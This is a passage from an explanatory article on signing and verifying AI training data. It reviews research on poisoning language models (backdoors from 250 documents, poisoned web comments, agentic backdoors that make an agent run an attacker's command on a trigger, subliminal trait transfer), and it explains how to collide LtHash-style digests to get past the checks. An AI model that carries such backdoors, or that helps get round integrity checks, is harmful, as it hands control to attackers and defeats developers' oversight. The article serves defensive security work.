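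Whether a company may use data depends partly on contextual integrity, meaning whether the use fits the expectations under which the data was collected. The Schneier essay describes a smart speaker that records family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles. The recordings may be accurate and complete, but the family never expected this use. A checkpoint can include a licence, but the signer may be wrong about whether it applies.

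Complying with copyright and privacy law can also make integrity harder to protect. It is one reason maintainers publish lists of image addresses instead of the images themselves, which makes split-view poisoning possible. But if a woman takes down a photograph of herself, anyone who later downloads the images on the list won't get it. A signed central copy would still contain the photograph and pass every check.

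### A few hundred documents

The remaining assumption is that the data are safe to train on. Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, so an attacker seemed to need more poisoned documents for a larger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish.

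The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

So few poisoned pages are hard to find by sampling. Suppose 250 of the collector's 10,000,000 pages are poisoned and a reviewer reads 10,000 pages chosen at random. About 78% of the time, the sample will contain no poisoned pages. If it does contain one, the reviewer may not recognise it.

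The study tested only simple backdoors, which made models produce gibberish, switch language or comply with harmful requests. It did not test whether a backdoor introduced during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It also assumed that the poisoned documents reached the training set. Two papers from 2026 examine these points.

#### Getting past the filter

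Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment under a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on stored pages from Common Crawl, a large public web crawl, without posting anything. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments on those pages survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
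- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the rules for language, format and quality.

Together these give about 0.13%, twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a public training dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The collector and filter would have worked correctly, and their checkpoints would be accurate.

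Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but later training on clean conversations removed most of it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with at least 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

#### Surviving later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent could run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran such a command at least once in 32 tries for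 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

These two results may be compatible. Clean text contains plenty of information about Boeing and Airbus that can correct a bias, but it may contain nothing that contradicts a rule about an invented trigger. Hu and colleagues also used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the earlier study's 250 documents contained. The attack still sometimes worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

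Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The NSA guidance advises operators to suspect an attack if a model's performance changes abruptly, but a backdoor like this one causes no such change until somebody uses the trigger.

### Data written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Such text can look harmless to any reader and still influence a model trained on it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the preference, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named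 owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave harmfully passed on some of that behaviour too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues extended the test to ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins rephrased statements about unrelated subjects, and automated checks confirmed that the meaning hadn't changed. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points. It rose by 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, dolphins and eagles.

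Later work disagrees about how serious this is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect in openly available models depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. The effect also generally faded when the student's opening instructions in testing differed from those in training. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with matching instructions, but in only 13% with no instructions. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so they could not examine the conditions behind many of the original results.

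*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the original effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related attack that works across model families and survived all 11 data-cleaning methods they tried. Even a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Unlike in the study with 250 documents, success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, so a small amount of it in a large dataset might have little effect.

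The attacker could also choose a more harmful trait than a liking for owls. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that neutral-looking stories and code can transmit particular social biases. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits usually faded or held steady in a chain of models that each learned from the one before. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

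#### Recording which model wrote the data

This information is difficult to recover from the data afterwards. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples and found that they don't reliably identify the examples responsible. Other ways of preventing the transfer require developers to know in advance which trait to look for (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026).

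A signed checkpoint can record where data came from when they are new. Gisler and colleagues think that tracking provenance and testing the teacher directly may still work where inspecting the text fails. The teacher's name isn't enough for this, because in many of these experiments the teacher was an ordinary model with a few sentences of instructions. A developer who tested the same model without those instructions would find nothing unusual. The checkpoint should therefore include digests of the teacher's weights, its instructions and the prompts it answered.

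### What provenance adds

Even when data may have been bad before it was signed, the signed record narrows down who could have corrupted it. If the collector hashed a page on 2 November, someone who bought the domain on 10 November can't have written the version in the dataset. The remaining suspects are whoever controlled the page when the collector downloaded it and anyone who could interfere with the collector.

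Signed checkpoints also help a company remove a bad source. Suppose the company learns in December that somebody bought an expired recipe site on 3 October and filled it with false medical advice. If the collector signed a list of every record's address and download time, an engineer can find all the pages downloaded from that site since 3 October, remove them, keep the older recipes and sign a new version of the dataset. The engineer can then follow the links between checkpoints to find the models trained on the bad pages. Without these records, the company might have to discard the whole crawl or search 10 million pages for suspicious text.

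This search can begin only after somebody suspects the site, and a backdoor may give no reason for suspicion. Deleting the pages also doesn't change a model already trained on them. Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but the one in Hu and colleagues' agents survived it, and Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Finally, signing can deter people who have something to lose. The NSA guidance advises companies to require suppliers to certify formally that their data contain no known compromised material. A supplier who signs a false certificate risks losing the contract, and a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples under a personal key knows that the company can trace each one. Deterrence is much weaker for the open web, because a stranger who leaves comments under thousands of articles signs nothing, and the signature on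 the collected data identifies only whoever collected it.

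## Cost, failed checks and adoption

Signing a dataset takes very little computation, because the signature covers only a short statement. In tests by Gan and Ghodsi, signing a statement with a single digest took about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Most of the computation goes into hashing, which has to read every byte of the data.

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function, or roughly 300 megabytes a second. At this speed, the filter would need about three minutes to hash the collector's 51.2 gigabytes. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, would take about 56 hours, but a hundred machines could divide up the shards and finish in about half an hour. One such check would add little time to a training run that lasts weeks.

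Checking data during training is harder. Data can change after it is checked, so the safest time to hash a record is just before the model trains on it. A training program that goes through the data several times then has to hash every record on each pass without leaving expensive graphics processors idle.

### Why training makes checking awkward

Trainers usually shuffle their data. If a trainer picks 32 records at random from 1,000 shards, they will come from about 31 or 32 different shards. The manifest contains one digest per shard, so the trainer would have to read about 1.6 gigabytes of shards to check those 160 kilobytes of records.

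A batch can also mix records from several providers. About a fifth of the merged dataset in the example comes from the publishers, so a batch of 32 would contain about six of their records. If each provider signed only its own dataset, no single signature covers the batch.

The data may never pass through the computer's main processor, where ordinary signing tools run. NVIDIA's GPUDirect moves data straight from storage into the memory of a graphics processor. Checking the data on the main processor would mean giving up this direct transfer.

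### How Sentry checks data during training

Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, does the hashing on the graphics processor and keeps one running digest for each provider:

1. Before publishing a dataset, the provider hashes every record, adds the digests together and signs the total.
2. During training, a batch arrives in the graphics processor's memory, and Sentry groups its records by provider.
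3. Sentry hashes each record and adds the result to the running total for its provider.
4. The batch goes on to any further preparation, such as cropping or rotating images, and then to the model.
5. After the last batch, Sentry compares each running total with the one that the provider signed, and verifies the signatures.

Shuffling the records doesn't change the totals, because addition gives the same result in any order. The method also suits training on many processors at once, since each can keep its own totals for the records it reads, and these only have to be added together at the end.

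Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on CIFAR-10 (small images) and HellaSwag (short texts). They compared it with a pipeline that did the same work on a 64-core CPU. The table shows the share of the data pipeline's running time spent hashing and verifying signatures, with batches of 32 records.

| Dataset | Records | Sentry | Main processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 13% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | 40,000 texts | 5% | 76% |

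These are shares of the time spent loading and preparing data, not of the whole training run. If the next batch is ready before the model has finished with the current one, checking may not delay training. Increasing the number of providers from one to 128 lengthened the checking by only 15%, and verifying all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

The datasets were tiny, though. All the images in CIFAR-10's training set take up about 154 megabytes, about as much as three of the collector's shards. The tests also ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through the main processor's memory, so they didn't measure Sentry with the direct connection it was designed for. A company training on terabytes would need to repeat the measurements on its own storage and processors.

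Sentry hashes each record in its raw form, so it works only when the provider and the trainer have exactly the same bytes. Saving an image as a JPEG discards some detail and changes the pixel values, so the image will no longer match the publisher's digest. Text that a separate node has already turned into tokens won't match either, so the tokeniser in the example pipeline would have to compute and sign new totals.

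Gan and Ghodsi describe an image's digest as covering its pixels, with the label in a separate field. If the digest covers only the pixels, an attacker could relabel every cat as a dog without changing the total. Hashing the image and its label together would prevent this.

#### Atlas's overhead

Spoczynski and colleagues measured the overhead of Atlas, which records each step of a pipeline with evidence from trusted hardware. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mainly from producing the signed records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

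The paper describes these tests as preliminary and leaves fuller measurements to later work. The tests covered fine-tuning of models from two fairly small projects, so the 8% figure may not apply to a large training run. The work of producing records depends partly on how often the pipeline changes something, while the work of training grows with the size of the model, so the percentage could fall or rise.

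### Adding digests together

Sentry's order-independent hash is called LtHash. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* explains that the company adopted it to protect a database that many machines copy and update. LtHash turns each record into a long digest, splits the digest into 16-bit numbers, and adds the digests number by number, modulo 65,536.

A smaller version shows how this works. Suppose each digest has only two numbers, and sums start again from 0 at 100:

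| Record | Digest |
|---|---|
| A | (37, 82) |
| B | (91, 15) |
| C | (64, 40) |
| Total | (92, 37) |

The first numbers add up to 192, which becomes 92, and the second add up to 137, which becomes 37. If a trainer reads C and A in one batch, its running total is (1, 22). When B arrives in the next batch, the total becomes (92, 37), as it should.

If the collector replaces B with a corrected page whose digest is (20, 66), it subtracts B's old digest, (91, 15), from the total and adds the new one, giving (21, 88). It doesn't have to read A or C again. For a crawl of 10,000,000 pages with a few hundred daily corrections, this avoids almost all of the hashing.

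#### Repeated records

Because LtHash sums restart at 0 when they reach 65,536, adding the same number 65,536 times leaves a sum unchanged. An attacker can therefore add 65,536 copies of a poisoned page to a dataset without changing its LtHash total.

A signed record count would reveal the extra pages but would not catch every attack. If a crawl contained 65,536 identical error pages, an attacker could replace all of them with copies of one poisoned page without changing the count or the total.

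Socket's page on the LtHash software library *lukechampine.com/lthash* describes the collision and the usual remedy, which is to hash each record together with a unique index. Facebook uses its database row numbers as the index. The trainer must also check that no index appears twice, because an attacker could otherwise repeat the same record and index 65,536 times. Tracking the indexes takes one bit per record, or about 1.3 megabytes for the merged dataset. Gan and Ghodsi describe an index for the blocks of a model, but not for the records of a dataset.

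#### The length of the digest

The more serious problem is that Sentry's digests are short. Facebook's version of LtHash outputs 2 kilobytes, made up of 1,024 16-bit numbers. *SIMD-0215*, a proposal for the Solana blockchain, uses the same length. Sentry's digests are 64 bytes and contain only 32 such numbers.

For an ordinary hash function, 64 bytes would be more than enough. Sums are easier to attack because an attacker can combine many records. The attacker makes millions of slightly different versions of each poisoned record, then searches for a combination whose digests add up to the required total. Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha (2016), in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash*, give a rough formula for the security of a closely related hash against the best known attack of this kind. With n for the length of the digest in bits:

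security in bits ≈ 2√n

By the formula, an attack takes about 2^45 steps (35 trillion) against Sentry's 512 bits, which is feasible with ordinary hardware, and 2^256 against Facebook's 16,384 bits, which is far beyond any computer. The formula is only a guide for LtHash, and the easiest form of the attack on Sentry would involve replacing millions of records. An attacker who replaced about 1,000 would need roughly 2^57 steps and a great deal of memory. That would be difficult, but 2^57 is well below the 2^128 steps that cryptographers normally want an attack to require.

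The attack becomes much easier if records can repeat. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues calculate that a standard algorithm can find a collision in a 1,600-bit version of the related hash by using 230 records, each repeated fewer than about 15,000 times. For a 512-bit version, the same calculation gives about 130 records, none repeated more than about 230 times. A dishonest provider could use such a collision to get a harmless dataset approved and later deliver a different one with the same digest.

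As published, Sentry's dataset check should catch accidental damage and careless tampering, but a capable attacker could probably get past it. Lengthening the digest to 2 kilobytes would fix this, but it would take extra computation that the published timings don't include. For a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 bytes, producing the longer digest would take a little over twice as many hashing steps.

Maitin-Shepard and colleagues offer an alternative that adds points on an elliptic curve instead of lists of numbers. Its digests are shorter, at about 32 bytes, and repeated records don't weaken it in practice. In their tests, it processed over 3 million records a second. But its security depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so it is a poor match for the quantum-resistant signatures that the NSA and its partners recommend.

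### A result that arrives too late

Sentry can't compare its running total with the signed one until it has read the provider's whole dataset. By then, the model has trained on every record, including any bad ones. Developers often train large language models on most of their text only once, so the check would finish at about the same time as the training. If the totals don't match, Sentry also can't tell which record was wrong.

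The result is still useful if the company treats the model as provisional until the result arrives. The trainer can leave the saved model weights unsigned, and the company can hold back their release, until all the totals match. This protects users, but if the totals don't match, the company has still paid for the computing used in training.

Signing a separate total for each shard does little to provide earlier results if the trainer shuffles the whole dataset, because the last of a shard's 10,000 records will on average turn up when training is 99.99% complete. The trainer could instead shuffle within groups of ten shards and check the totals after each group. With 1,000 shards, it would then detect a problem after using at most 1% more of the data. This shuffles the data less thoroughly, which may matter if neighbouring shards contain similar pages.

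A trainer with enough memory can check each record before using it. The SHA-256 digests of all 10,200,000 records in the merged dataset take up about 326 megabytes, which fits easily in a modern server's memory. The trainer verifies this list once, then looks up every record as it arrives and rejects any that doesn't match. For ten billion records, the list would take up 320 gigabytes, so a running total becomes more attractive.

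### When a check fails

A failed check shows a mismatch but not its cause, which could be an attack, a worn-out disk or an engineer who forgot to update a manifest. The right response depends on which check failed.

| What failed | Sensible first response |
|---|---|
| The digest of one shard | Fetch the shard again, preferably from another copy |
| Many digests, all on one machine | Move the job elsewhere and test the machine |
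| The signature on the checkpoint | Stop, because the digests in it are no longer trustworthy |
| The expiry date | Find out whether the signer is late or somebody is blocking updates |
| A running total after the last batch | Hold back the model and check the shards one by one |

The pipeline should record every failure, even when a second attempt succeeds. One bad download means little, but if the same machine fails five times in a week, it may have a fault like the one at Facebook. Engineers should also keep the rejected shard so they can compare it with a good copy and see what changed. A single flipped bit suggests a different cause than 40 rewritten pages do.

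If the model has already trained on a bad shard, the company can go back to weights it saved earlier. Suppose the trainer saves the weights every night, and the company discovers on day 9 that the trainer read a damaged shard on day 6. The company can restart training from the weights saved at the end of day 5, losing a little over three days of work. It can only do this if the trainer logged which shards it read each day.

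#### Continuing without the bad data

A small mismatch can matter, because the amount of altered data is a poor measure of the danger. Accidental damage to a few pages among 10,000,000 usually has little effect on what a model learns, but as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

Setting the shard aside and continuing with the rest is safer, but it lets an attacker keep chosen data out of training without getting any false records past the checks. Suppose the collector wrote each language to separate shards, and nearly all the Swahili pages are in 12 of the 1,000. An attacker changes one byte in each of the 12. The trainer correctly rejects them all and continues with 98.8% of its data, and the resulting model can barely read or write Swahili.

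Two precautions reduce this risk. The collector can spread its records randomly across the shards, so that losing 12 shards would remove only about 1.2% of the Swahili pages. The trainer can also stop after a set number of rejected shards, such as three, and wait for a person to investigate.

#### Exploiting an automatic stop

If training stops after every failed check, an attacker can easily cause expensive delays. For example, if a company pays $3 an hour for each of 1,000 graphics processors and every stop wastes two hours, changing one byte costs the company $6,000, and the attacker can do it again the next day.

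The delays can also wear down the people who respond to them. After the fifth stop in a week, with a deadline approaching, an engineer may decide the checking program is faulty and turn it off. An attacker who has been causing the stops can then tamper with the data without the program detecting it.

The company can make stops rarer without weakening the checks. It can verify the whole dataset before it reserves any graphics processors, then copy the data to storage that only the trainer can write to. It can also keep a second verified copy, so that the trainer can replace a bad shard automatically and send an alert instead of stopping. If somebody needs to override a check, a second person should have to approve the decision, and the trainer's signed checkpoint should record the override so that anyone who later finds a problem in the model will know that one of its inputs failed verification.

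Stopping is harder to justify for a system already in use. If a hospital's AI system looks up drug information in a database and the latest update fails its check, shutting the system down could do more harm than using yesterday's verified version. But that version may lack an urgent warning, so the system needs to show its users how old the information is, and somebody has to set a maximum age in advance.

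### What official guidance asks for

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends storing training data in a signed, append-only database and verifying the database's certificate each time a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the developer should abort training and audit the whole database for changes. Users who download listed files from the web should discard any that don't match their hashes.

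The two instructions fit different kinds of failure. An invalid certificate puts the entire database in doubt, so a full audit makes sense. Discarding a single damaged file is enough, as long as someone notices when many files are being discarded or when the discarded files have something in common.

Besides signatures on original and revised data, the guidance recommends signing a dataset when it enters the organisation. It also recommends storing each lasting change to a record as a new entry with a description of the change. Temporary changes, such as cropping an image during training, don't need an entry. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that organisations sometimes have to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only database. An organisation could reconcile the two by making only the list of digests and changes append-only and keeping the data in separate storage that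 allows deletion.

The guidance suggests both checksums and cryptographic hashes for detecting tampering, although checksums reliably detect only accidental corruption. It is advisory, and its intended readers include US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It doesn't prescribe a file format that would let one organisation's tools verify another's datasets.

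#### The 2026 supply-chain guidance

A second set of guidance covers everything an AI developer gets from others, including data, models, software and hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) last updated its edition in March 2026 and lists the NSA and agencies from six other countries as partners. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition from New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ), states more explicitly that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source, so they don't reveal changes made before publication.

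For outside data, the guidance therefore adds a quarantine, in which an organisation stores the data on isolated systems, scans them for poisoning and other malicious content, and moves them to its internal systems only after they pass. It also suggests training several models on different datasets or subsets and comparing their answers. If one model behaves differently from the rest, its training data should be checked more closely. This method can catch bad data with valid signatures, but it multiplies the cost of training, and the guidance accepts that it may not be practical when the risk is low.

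According to NCSC-NZ, methods that track every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. Agencies therefore expect organisations to use hashes and signatures now, but do not yet expect complete provenance chains.

#### C2PA's format for datasets

C2PA, the industry standard that some cameras use to sign photographs, has a format that could carry such a history. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply the standard's signed records, called Content Credentials, to training data. A dataset in one file needs one credential with the file's hash. For a dataset in many files, a top-level credential lists each file and its hash, much like a signed manifest. A photograph in the dataset can also keep the credential from its camera.

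C2PA can store a credential inside an image or video, but not inside the text and binary files that hold most other datasets. For those files, the credential goes in a separate file that points to the data. Somebody could delete that separate file, so recipients still need a rule to reject unsigned data.

The guidance recommends separate credentials for the parts of a dataset used for training, testing and evaluation. A developer who signs these parts before training can't later move the hardest questions out of the test without leaving evidence. C2PA suggests that statistical analysis of the parts could also prove that nobody chose them selectively. Someone would have to run that analysis separately, on the records fixed by the credentials.

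One of the guidance's code examples names SHA-1 as the hash function for a model file. Researchers published a collision for SHA-1 in 2017, so developers who copy the example should replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, which most of the other examples use.

### Signed models and signed datasets

Companies have made more progress on signing models than on signing datasets. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, which calls NGC the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA used the OpenSSF format and reports that adding it to the publishing process caused little disruption.

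CoSAI's paper, approved in September 2025, focuses on models, but CoSAI expects the same approach to work for datasets "once the software components are in place". The OpenSSF format can already cover datasets, but developers lack support for it in the programs that download, convert and load data.

Public examples for datasets are more modest. Several large image datasets now include image hashes, but a list of hashes is not a signature. C2PA's guidance links to a sample dataset with signed parts for training, testing and evaluation, but each part contains a single video, so it shows how the format works but not how it is used at scale. Companies may also sign datasets internally without announcing it, and outsiders could not count those cases.

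Signing is probably more widely adopted for models than for datasets because models are easier to sign and more obviously dangerous. A developer usually releases a model as a finished set of files, while a dataset may change every week and have dozens of owners. Some model files can also run code when somebody opens them, a threat that security teams already know from other software. NCSC-NZ reports that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites in 2025 without triggering the sites' security checks.

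Hubs could speed up adoption by verifying signatures themselves. CoSAI recommends doing this between upload and download, and rejecting files with invalid signatures or with additions that the manifest doesn't list. A hub that applied this rule to datasets would protect users who never run their own checks, but they would have to trust the hub.

The number of signed files is also weak evidence of how many people verify them. NVIDIA's record shows that a large publisher can sign everything it releases, but not how many of its customers check the signatures before loading a model. Many may skip the check, just as most popular download scripts for the two older face datasets ignored the image hashes.
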